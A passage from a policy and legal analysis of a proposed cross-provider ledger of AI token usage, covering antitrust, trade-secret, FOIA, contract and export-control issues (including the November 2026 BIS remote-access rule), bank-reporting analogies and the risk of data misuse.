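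The bill's fate is uncertain. In mid-September, NDTV Profit carried a story in which an unnamed source said Congress had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though the headline suggests that it didn't last. Lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to the defence bill around December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The exemption had therefore apparently not become law by then, whether or not it was still in the draft.

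### Guidance and business-review letters

The DOJ and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty without Congress, as they did for cybersecurity. In 2014, when companies were hesitant to warn competitors about attacks, the agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement concerned technical data such as malware signatures, which Mondaq contrasts with information about prices, output, customers, costs and plans. Congress still passed an exemption the following year, in part because a policy statement can't protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law.

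General guidance on cooperation between competitors is missing too. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on an update in July. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November, when the Chamber published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption for AI safety but would have welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all.

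Several panellists recommended business-review letters. A company that wants one describes its plan to the DOJ, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw in several companies' models. The delay would matter much less for a ledger, because its rules would stay the same for years and its founders could describe them in full before any provider shared data.

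The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the antitrust damages that certain registered joint ventures and standards bodies can face, but it may not cover a shared ledger. It excludes exchanges of sales and price information that a venture doesn't reasonably need for its purpose, and a ledger of customers' purchases is not obviously research, production or standard-setting.

### Which of these would cover usage totals

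Nearly all the cooperation at issue in 2026 concerns threats. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested developers combat distillation by sharing signs of suspicious accounts, their network origins, patterns of behaviour and coded prompts. A list of the more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would fit the Banks–Schiff bill well, and could fit new guidance modelled on the 2014 statement. The cement case would also support sharing the list under existing law, because the accounts involved deceit.

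Routine usage totals are harder to fit within the 2014 statement or the Banks–Schiff bill. They consist of output and customer data, which the statement did not cover. The bill excludes exchanges of price and cost information but doesn't mention volumes. A contributor could argue that the firm's 140 billion tokens relate to a listed risk, but it would have to prove this, and most large customers pose no such risk. Quarterly statistics would fail the bill's requirement that sharing serve only a security purpose, because investors and economists would also use them.

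A voluntary cap has a better chance of exemption under the bill, because it expressly allows agreements to limit AI use. The suppliers would have to tie the limit of 100 billion tokens to a specific risk, such as AI that improves itself, and notify the DOJ first. They could then argue that the figures needed to enforce the limit serve the same purpose. If the keeper also sold market research based on those figures, the suppliers would probably lose the exemption.

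Without a new statute, the keeper of a statistics ledger could use the Agri Stats terms as a starting point and ask the DOJ for a business-review letter. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, but they would have little to challenge if the keeper published quarterly totals to everyone and the totals revealed no developer's sales. A letter for a voluntary cap would be much harder to get, because the DOJ would have to approve an agreement among competitors to turn away a paying customer.

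## Trade secrets, contracts and conflicts of interest

Even if privacy law allowed every entry in the ledger and the DOJ had approved the whole plan, Developer B might refuse to tell a keeper that it sells the firm 50 billion tokens a day. B might regard the figure as a trade secret, its contract with the firm might forbid the disclosure, or the keeper might want the firm's business for itself.

### What makes a usage figure a secret

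Under the U.S. Code (2021), any kind of financial or business information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. B's figure for the firm probably meets both conditions, provided B limits which staff can see it. Sales of that size are worth about $11 million a year at Anthropic's October prices, so a rival would have good reason to want the figure.

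Customer lists are a standard example of a trade secret, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2016) mentions them along with pricing information. According to *Trade Secrets Under TUTSA*, the Texas statute names both financial data and customer lists, while the model law it is based on names neither. However, *Analysis of the DTSA*, which covers the federal statute that lets companies sue over stolen secrets, notes that customer lists are among the most litigated kinds of information and that courts protect them only if they meet the general definition of a trade secret.

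If the firm has announced that it uses B's model, the fact that it is a customer is no longer secret, but the volume it buys may be. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its prospectus, giving the number of its large customers without naming even the two largest.

The firm may also regard its total of 140 billion tokens as a secret of its own, because a sudden rise could reveal a new product to whoever kept the ledger.

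The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information on much the same conditions, and it does not affect laws that require companies to give secrets to public authorities.

### Giving a secret to the government

A company loses its property right in a trade secret if it tells the secret to someone with no duty to protect it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). B should therefore have a private keeper sign a confidentiality agreement before sending it anything. When the keeper is a government agency, B's protection depends largely on the legal guarantees in force when B submitted its figures.

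Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety research that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency disclose much of this research and use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government had taken its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property in this sense, but reached different results for research submitted under different rules:

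| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | An explicit promise to protect designated trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and compensation fell short |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data in stated ways | No |

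Congress could thus protect providers by writing a promise of confidentiality into the law that created the ledger. A later Congress could still publish the figures but would owe compensation. The Court would not have blocked the disclosure, so B might receive payment only after its rivals had learned who its customers were.

Without a promise of confidentiality, providers would have a weaker claim, though perhaps not as weak as Monsanto's. The Court found that Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect the government to keep its data confidential, relying on the pesticide industry's long history of public concern and regulation. AI companies have been regulated for less time. Monsanto also submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell a product, while a new reporting duty might give companies already selling AI nothing in return.

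The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, not only trade secrets but also information about a company's operations, its confidential statistics, or the amount or source of its income and spending. An employee who leaked B's sales to the firm could be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from office. But the Act doesn't stop disclosures that another law authorises, and the Court held in *Monsanto* that it does not guarantee confidentiality. Justice O'Connor disagreed on that point, arguing that the Act's criminal penalties gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the EPA's later promise did. The Act would not normally cover a private trustee's employees, so their contracts would need their own penalties.

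### Public-records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, so a rival could request B's figures. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, leading courts define a trade secret narrowly, as something used in making a product. A token count would therefore have to qualify as confidential commercial information.

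The leading case on that category concerned sales figures much like B's. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from the federal food-aid program. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. It rejected an older test that required substantial competitive harm. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have also required genuine harm to the owner's business.

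Any agency that wants providers' cooperation should therefore promise confidentiality before it collects anything. Courts have refused to apply the exemption where an agency announced that it would disclose the information. B would also need to restrict access to its figures and mark them confidential.

A separate FOIA provision has brought back some proof of harm by requiring agencies to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects. A federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the company's commercial interests, while a district court in California treated the loss of confidentiality as enough. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a court let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of Tyson Foods' filings on climate-friendly beef labels because competitive harm was reasonably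 foreseeable. B could probably prove such harm for last week's sales to the firm, but would find it harder for sales from five years ago.

Pooled totals may not qualify for Exemption 4, which covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. But courts have applied it to figures that agencies calculated from companies' submissions, and to agency comments from which outsiders could work out a company's data. The firm's total would have a good chance of protection, since it concerns one company and comes from only four suppliers. A national total from 50 providers would be harder to withhold, though there would also be less reason to do so.

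An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act used to bar agencies from releasing records covered by Exemption 4, because the federal appeals court in Washington read the Act as covering at least everything within that exemption. The Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, so some figures may now fall within it but outside the Trade Secrets Act, and an agency could choose to release them. A ledger statute could prohibit their disclosure outright.

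### What contracts permit

B's contract with the firm can forbid a disclosure that the law allows. Providers' standard terms differ and large customers negotiate their own, but these contracts commonly treat content separately from account and billing data. A promise to keep the firm's prompts and replies private would not rule out a ledger of usage records.

A general confidentiality clause could bar B from sending the firm's token count to a keeper. These clauses often protect nonpublic information that one party discloses to the other. B could argue that the firm never disclosed the count, because B's own meter produced it, but the firm could reply that the count reveals how its business works. B would be taking a risk if it relied on its own reading of the clause and sent the count anyway.

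Most commercial confidentiality clauses allow disclosures required by law, though the provider must often notify the customer first. That exception would cover disclosures to a mandatory ledger but not to a voluntary one. An industry code, an agency's informal request or an antitrust exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill would allow but not require B to share the firm's figure, so B would still need the firm's consent. Quarterly statistics are easier to share, because a sum over many customers reveals nothing about any one of them.

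Providers could obtain consent by adding a reporting clause to their contracts, but the customers that matter most to a ledger might be the last to accept the clause. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes how the largest cloud providers offer private discounts to customers that commit to a level of spending. A customer with a three-year commitment could refuse any change until renewal.

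Private discounts also complicate asking customers for their bills. A supplier that wants to hide a discount from other buyers may forbid the customer to reveal the price it pays. The ledger's keeper could avoid this problem by collecting token counts without prices.

Some developers offer business customers zero retention, which means they don't store prompts and replies once a request is finished. OpenAI said in 2025 that the order to preserve chat logs in the *Times* case did not affect customers with such terms. A ledger could still include these customers' use, because the developer has to count tokens to bill them. But if a keeper later suspected misuse, there would be no stored prompts or replies to read.

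According to Ramzanali, the FTC found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, included revenue sharing, exclusive rights, spending commitments and exchanges of information. Cloud P may therefore know more about developer A's business than it could learn from its own sales, under partnership terms that forbid it to tell anyone else. A mandatory ledger would need to override those terms as well as the ones in the customer's contract.

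### A cloud as keeper

The largest cloud providers have secure data centers, meter large volumes of use and already sell models from several developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 66% of the cloud market at the end of 2024. Any of them could probably run a ledger sooner than a new organization could.

They also have stakes in the companies whose figures they would hold. Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that their parent companies are at once suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of AI developers. As of September 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested at least $2 billion for a stake of about 14%. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI for a claim to 49% of its profits up to a limit. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned that claim into a stake of about 27%. In November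 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic too. New share issues since then will have changed the percentages.

A cloud provider can still compete with a developer it has invested in. Google profits when Anthropic's sales rise, but it also sells its own Gemini models to the same customers.

There is some evidence that cloud providers act on such conflicts. Ramzanali cites FTC findings that the largest providers gave better prices to business partners, especially AI companies they had invested in, and that one delayed a startup's supply of scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. Ramzanali also cites weaker evidence, companies' longstanding complaints that Amazon copies the products of businesses that use its cloud, and uses both to argue for legislation separating cloud providers from their parent companies' other businesses.

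A smaller cloud provider might not be neutral. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI, has Nvidia and OpenAI among its investors and Microsoft, OpenAI and Alphabet among its customers.

Heim and colleagues, who proposed that cloud providers keep the records, acknowledged these ties but expected their scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to the few customers with very large workloads. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a shared ledger, because those are the customers rivals most want to win, and under the earlier proposal each provider would keep records only of its own customers.

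If cloud P ran the ledger, it would learn that the firm buys 50 billion tokens a day from B, which P's accounts don't show. P could then offer the firm a discount on A's model if it moved that work. P would also have a reason to enforce the cap slowly, since warning the firm could reduce P's sales to it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 addresses part of this conflict. It bars "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission, from competing with their business users by using nonpublic data that those users or their customers generate on the platform. The Act covers a cloud service only after the Commission designates it. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

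Even for a designated cloud, the ban would cover only some of the ledger's data. It would cover A's sales through P, because A makes them on P's platform. It would not cover B's figures, which P would receive only because B reports them to the ledger. B might not use P's cloud at all. The ledger's rules would therefore need their own ban on commercial use, which would be hard to enforce. An outsider can't easily tell whether P's sales staff offered the firm a discount because they had seen B's figures or because they guessed well.

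### What a rival could infer from daily figures

Pooled figures reveal more than a leak of B's figures would. Suppose P's sales staff can see every entry, and B's sales to the firm fall overnight from 50 billion tokens to 12 billion. If they saw only B's figures, they might think the firm had finished a project. But if they also see that A's direct sales rose from 40 billion to 78 billion on the same day and the firm's total is still 140 billion, they can tell that the work has almost certainly moved to A.

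Price cuts show up differently in the ledger. Say B privately offers the firm 20% off, and the firm's use of B's model rises from 50 billion to 65 billion tokens a day. B earns 4% more from the firm, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. P can't see the discount, but it can see B's extra 15 billion tokens and an equal drop at the other suppliers, so it could match the offer within days.

If B announces the same price cut publicly, a rival can compare B's sales to every customer before and after. It might find that use rises by about 1.5% for each 1% off the price. The rival would learn this without taking the risk to revenue that B took.

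### The cost of old or rounded figures

Contributors could protect themselves by sending figures late, as the Agri Stats settlement requires for reports to competitors, or by sending ranges instead of exact numbers. Neither removes all the harm, and both make a cap harder to enforce:

| | Exact and daily | Daily, in bands of 25 billion | Exact, 90 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discount lifts B's sales from 50 to 65 billion | Visible at once | Hidden, as both fall in the band from 50 to 75 billion | Visible too late to match quickly |
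| B's sales fall from 50 to 12 billion | Visible at once | Visible at once | Visible after 90 days |
| The firm is a large customer of B | Visible | Visible | Visible, and probably still true |
| The keeper can enforce a daily cap | Yes | Only when the total is clearly over or under | No |

Pricing decisions lose their value to a rival faster than customer identities do. A discount from three months ago may have ended, but large customers don't change suppliers often. Ramzanali lists the costs of leaving a cloud provider, which include retraining staff, rewriting software and paying fees to move data out. If a rival learned in January who B's largest customers were in October, it would still have a useful list of companies to call.

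Delayed reporting would make a daily cap nearly useless. The firm is 40 billion tokens a day over the limit, so if figures arrived 90 days late, it could exceed the limit by 3.6 trillion tokens before the keeper saw the first day's use. A project that needed only a month could use 4.2 trillion tokens and finish before anyone noticed. The keeper could fine the firm afterwards, which might be enough if the cap worked like a tax, but not if it was meant to stop a dangerous project.

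Bands fail because their uncertainty adds up across suppliers. The firm's four suppliers would report 25 to 50 billion, 25 to 50 billion, 50 to 75 billion and 0 to 25 billion. The total could be anywhere from 100 to 200 billion, so the keeper can't tell whether the firm has passed the limit. With *n* suppliers and bands of width *w*, the uncertainty is *n* × *w*. To know the firm's total to within 10 billion, the keeper would need bands of 2.5 billion, which would reveal B's sales almost exactly, as between 50 and 52.5 billion.

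Using bands as a first filter would work better. If the upper ends of a customer's bands add up to no more than 100 billion tokens, the customer can't be over the cap. A customer with four suppliers, each selling it less than 25 billion tokens a day, would pass this test every day. The keeper would ask for exact figures only when a customer failed the test. The firm would fail, so a cloud acting as keeper would still see exact daily figures for one of the customers it most wanted to win from B.

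## A government agency as keeper

A government agency doesn't sell AI, so it would have no commercial use for B's exact daily figures. It can also order all four suppliers to report, whereas a private keeper can only ask them to. Such an order would also remove most of the contractual and antitrust obstacles.

Suppose a law orders every provider to report customers who use more than 5 billion tokens a day. If providers A, P and B reported one firm's use under three different company names, the agency couldn't total it without finding out how the three companies were connected. It also couldn't add the figures if A reported tokens and P reported dollars. So the state needs a duty to report, a threshold, a common format, and an agency with the authority and staff to combine the reports.

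### American proposals from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed that cloud providers screen customers as banks do. Providers would check the identity of customers who bought more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the US government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme covered only frontier development. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can suspend a customer at any time but a seller can't take back a chip.

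The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, certify every year that they were doing so, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each provider would have reported only what it knew about its own customers. A second proposal, in September 2024, would have required American companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and on very large computing clusters. Neither proposal covered everyday use of finished models.

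Both drew on a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, and neither appears to have become final. He left in place his own 2021 order, which covers the identity checks but not the reports on AI training.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was closer to a ledger because it limited what a recipient could obtain from all its suppliers together. Without a license, a company in many countries could receive chips with a combined performance of 26,900,000 units a year, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. According to JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it met the terms and tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, when it reached the year's maximum. BIS also wanted notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 units or more. The rule thus relied on the buyer to add up its purchases,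 and the buyer had complete records but also an incentive to underreport. For larger sales, BIS planned to track each country's progress toward its allocation, but it never enforced the rule.

BIS also had a program for overseas data centers, announced in 2024. Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* explains that an approved data center could import chips without a separate license for each purchase. In return, the data center gave BIS a list of its customers, sent periodic reports and accepted inspections. BIS could have compared the lists to find customers that appeared on several of them, though data centers could choose whether to join the program.

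### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed both the AI Diffusion Rule and the data center program in November 2026. It replaced them with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments on it.

The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't lawfully buy. BIS had helped to create that gap. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls.

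Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS also treats a change of use as a transfer, so a data center that bought its chips lawfully needs a license before it lets covered companies pass the threshold, even if the chips never move.

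TPP stands for total processing performance, a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure of 758 H100s and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also exceed the threshold. As chips improve, fewer are therefore needed to reach a fixed TPP threshold.

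The rule requires chip suppliers to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centers the right to collect this information from customers who resell computing power or use it to serve others.

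Data centers that already served covered companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. The rule doesn't expressly define a "significant volume" of computing power for this purpose, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. The 60-day comment period ends on January 18, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster gives January 19, presumably because the 18th is a federal holiday.

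### Whose computing power counts

The rule does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each covered company or to all of them together. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, and the operative clause, as National Law Review quotes it, uses the plural. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Katten interprets the threshold as applying to each company and advises data centers to track it for each customer group. WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on this point. Until BIS clarifies it, a cautious data center would count all its covered customers together.

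The law firms do agree on which capacity the rule counts together. It counts the capacity of one data center or a group of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings may be far apart. The rule never combines the capacity of two data centers without such a link, even when the same customer rents from both.

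| Access by Chinese companies | Threshold for each company | Threshold for all together |
|---|---|---|
| One company has 15 million TPP at one data center | License needed | License needed |
| Three unrelated companies have 5 million each at one data center | No license | License needed |
| One company has 5 million at each of three linked data centers | License needed | License needed |
| One company has 5 million at each of three unlinked data centers | No license | No license |

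The last row would be the same with far more computing power, provided no single data center passed the threshold:

10 unlinked data centers × 757 H100s = 7,570 H100s, with no license required

Those chips would be awkward to use for training one large model. Training usually requires chips to exchange data constantly, and a customer that connected the ten sites to do so might turn them into linked data centers. Running a finished model is easier to split across sites, because any site can handle a request without involving the others. The gap is therefore widest for running models, which is the use a ledger is supposed to total.

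An older export rule has a similar gap. As BIS now interprets it, a supplier has needed a license since 2023 if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the computing power. A company that rents 40% of each of five data centers doesn't count as the main user of any of them.

The new rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip installed there hasn't been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule therefore doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents computing power from an American facility.

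### Capacity and model use

A customer's TPP measures how much its chips could do at full speed, regardless of how much the customer uses them. A customer could run 757 H100s day and night without exceeding the threshold, but would exceed it with 758 even if they all sat idle for a month. At 40% utilization and a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip, 757 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. By the rule of thumb for cloud Q's chips, that is enough to process about 1.3 trillion tokens with a model of 10 billion active parameters, or 33 billion with one of 400 billion. The 1.3 trillion tokens are 13 times the example's cap of 100 billion.

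Sales of ready-made models can still bring a data center under the rule. According to the rule's introduction, BIS counts computing power that reaches a covered company through an intermediary, including one that only provides AI models to that company. If developer A rented chips in Singapore and used them to serve a Chinese customer, the data center might need to know about that customer. But A would be serving thousands of customers from the same chips, and it is unclear how the data center would convert one customer's tokens into a share of the chips' TPP.

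Private companies keep most of the resulting records. Suppliers must be able to produce a data center's customer checks, but BIS does not regularly receive them. This arrangement may also bypass the Stored Communications Act, because a chip supplier that received a cloud provider's customer records could normally pass them on to BIS, as a private auditor could.

Exporters can ship chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new country licenses if they file monthly reports with BIS. Each report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). BIS could add up these shipments by parent company across competing exporters, but the resulting ledger would cover only chips delivered and wouldn't record who later rented them.

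The other report concerns "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. According to Legal 500, data centers can provide computing power for these systems without a license if someone reports the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed. If a Chinese retailer used several unlinked data centers this way, BIS could match the name across reports and add up the retailer's capacity. The rule therefore most resembles a customer ledger when it covers the uses that BIS considers least threatening.

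None of these customer records would include the firm in the example, because neither it nor its parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The legal basis for extending the rule to more customers is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale also questions whether existing law lets BIS regulate everything the new rule covers. A ledger of token use by ordinary customers would be even less related to chip exports, so it would almost certainly need its own statute.

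### The European Commission's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's design and training, including the computing power and energy used in training, and to give the European Commission that documentation on request. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any further information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. A developer that gives an incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

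The Act doesn't require developers to report each customer's use. The closest provision is Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users. The Commission therefore has good reason to ask A how many businesses use its model, but not how many tokens each one buys.

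Article 91 might let the Commission request one customer's figures in a particular case, for instance if it needed them to judge how A had responded to a serious incident. It would be a poor basis for daily reports on every large customer, because the information has to be necessary for checking whether A complies with the Act, and the Act sets no limit on how much a customer may use.

The power also applies to a model's developer, not to everyone who sells it. Cloud P normally has no such duties if it resells A's model unchanged, so the Commission would have to ask A about the 30 billion tokens that P sold to the firm. A may not know who bought them. The Commission couldn't use these powers to ask cloud Q about its chip rentals either. To keep a customer ledger, the Commission would need a new law that covered all three kinds of company and let it link their reports.

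### Bank reports to FinCEN

American banks have reported on their customers' cash transactions since the 1970s. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. FinCEN can search the reports from all the banks, while each bank sees only its own customers.

Under the long-standing threshold, a bank files a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. It must add up transactions at different branches if it knows they belong to the same person. It also reports activity it suspects is criminal. The standard forms have fields for names, addresses and taxpayer numbers, which let investigators find one person in reports from many banks. FinCEN received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to its review of that year. A ledger of several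 thousand large AI customers, each with one entry per provider per day, would be similar in size or smaller.

However, FinCEN can't add up transactions that nobody reported. A customer can deposit $36,000 in cash without triggering a cash report by putting $9,000 in each of four banks. Congress responded by making it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, whether at one bank or several. An AI ledger that recorded only use above a minimum amount would likewise miss use split into smaller amounts across providers.

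A similar ban would be harder to enforce against AI customers. Few people have an innocent reason to take $9,000 in cash to each of four banks in a day, but businesses often buy from more than one AI developer. Prosecutors would have to prove that a customer split its use to stay below the floor, and the customer could say it wanted a better price or a backup supplier.

A bank ordinarily learns nothing from FinCEN about a customer's dealings elsewhere, and it is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. This one-way flow of information would suit AI providers, but an agency that enforced a cap would have to send them some message back.

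Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, FinCEN can send banks the names of people or organisations that investigators suspect of terrorism or money laundering. The banks search their recent records and normally have two weeks to report any matches. Investigators then know which banks to approach for details. An agency could use the same method to find out which AI providers serve a suspected hacker, without keeping records on everyone else. But the method only works for customers the agency already suspects, so it couldn't find an unknown customer whose total use across providers had passed a cap.

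Section 314(b) lets a bank that registers with FinCEN share information directly with other registered institutions about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects it from lawsuits for doing so. The bank may use what it learns for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to keep an account, but not to win business. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to compare suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did when it warned other companies about the operator of the dating apps. The Banks–Schiff bill would protect some of this sharing without requiring the companies to register first.

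A 2021 law required many small companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, which would have helped investigators link shell companies to the people behind them. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. An agency keeping the ledger would therefore have to collect ownership information itself to tell whether several American customers had the same hidden owner.

### Statistical agencies

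Statistical agencies can also compel companies to report, but they may not use the answers to police those companies. The US Census Bureau can require businesses to complete its economic surveys, but Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to use their answers for anything except statistics, publish data that identify a company, or show the answers to other agencies. An employee who discloses the answers can go to prison for up to five years. A law first passed in 2002 gives similar protection to data that other federal agencies collect after promising to use them only for statistics, and the EU has comparable rules for its own statistics.

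Enforcers have tried to get around this protection. When the Federal Trade Commission could not obtain a paper company's census answers from the Census Bureau, it demanded the copies in the company's own files. The Supreme Court ruled for the Commission in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), and Congress changed the law the following year to protect those copies too. A ledger statute would need the same protection, because B's copy of its daily report would list its largest customers.

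Statistical agencies must also prevent readers from working out one company's figures from a published total. One common test, the *p*% rule, considers what the second-largest contributor could learn by subtracting its own figure. The agency withholds a total *T* if

*T* − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> < (*p*/100) × *x*<sub>1</sub>

where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the largest and second-largest contributions. With developers that supply 70, 29 and 1 billion tokens, the left side is 1 billion. If *p* is 10, the right side is 7 billion, so the agency withholds the total. It must then withhold some related totals as well, or a reader could recover the missing one by subtraction. Since a few developers make most of the leading models, a national total might pass this test while many breakdowns by industry or type of model failed.

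The Census Bureau would be good at matching customers. Its Business Register, which it compiles partly from tax records, already links business locations throughout the United States to the companies that own them. The Bureau could probably recognise most of the firm's American subsidiaries without asking the firm. But it could never tell BIS, or the firm's suppliers, that the firm had used 140 billion tokens.

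Congress could change that, but the statistics would become less reliable. Companies that expected to be penalized for their answers would have a reason to shade them, and some might become less candid in the Bureau's other surveys. An agency that enforces a cap should therefore collect its own figures, even though providers would have to report some of the same numbers twice.

### Misuse and theft

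A legislature can also suspend or repeal a confidentiality law. In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality for the war. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. In April 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that let immigration officials ask the Internal Revenue Service for people's addresses.

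A ledger limited to large companies would expose fewer people, but a government could still misuse it. A government in dispute with developer A could identify A's largest customers and press them to leave. It could also see which newspapers and universities depend on which models. If the agency also awarded contracts or reviewed mergers, customers would have little reason to believe that it would ignore the ledger when making those decisions.

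Giving officials access to the data also creates opportunities to steal it. A senior FinCEN adviser gave confidential bank reports to a journalist, and in 2020 news organisations around the world published stories based on more than 2,100 of them. The adviser, who regarded herself as a whistleblower, went to prison. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and obtained companies' results before publication. The Commission said traders used the results to make at least $4.1 million. Daily usage figures for a listed AI developer could be worth more to such traders, because they would reveal sales weeks before the company reported them.

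The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has been a target too. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read emails belonging to Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. An agency can reduce the damage from a breach by deleting old entries and recording every search, but a foreign intelligence service would still want a current list of the largest AI customers.

Many of the same thieves would target a private keeper. The distinctive danger of a government keeper is that the legal power that makes its ledger complete also lets it punish the companies whose records it holds. This risk is unnecessary for quarterly statistics but easier to justify for export control, where the state can't apply the law without knowing who the customer is.

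### Foreign customers and governments

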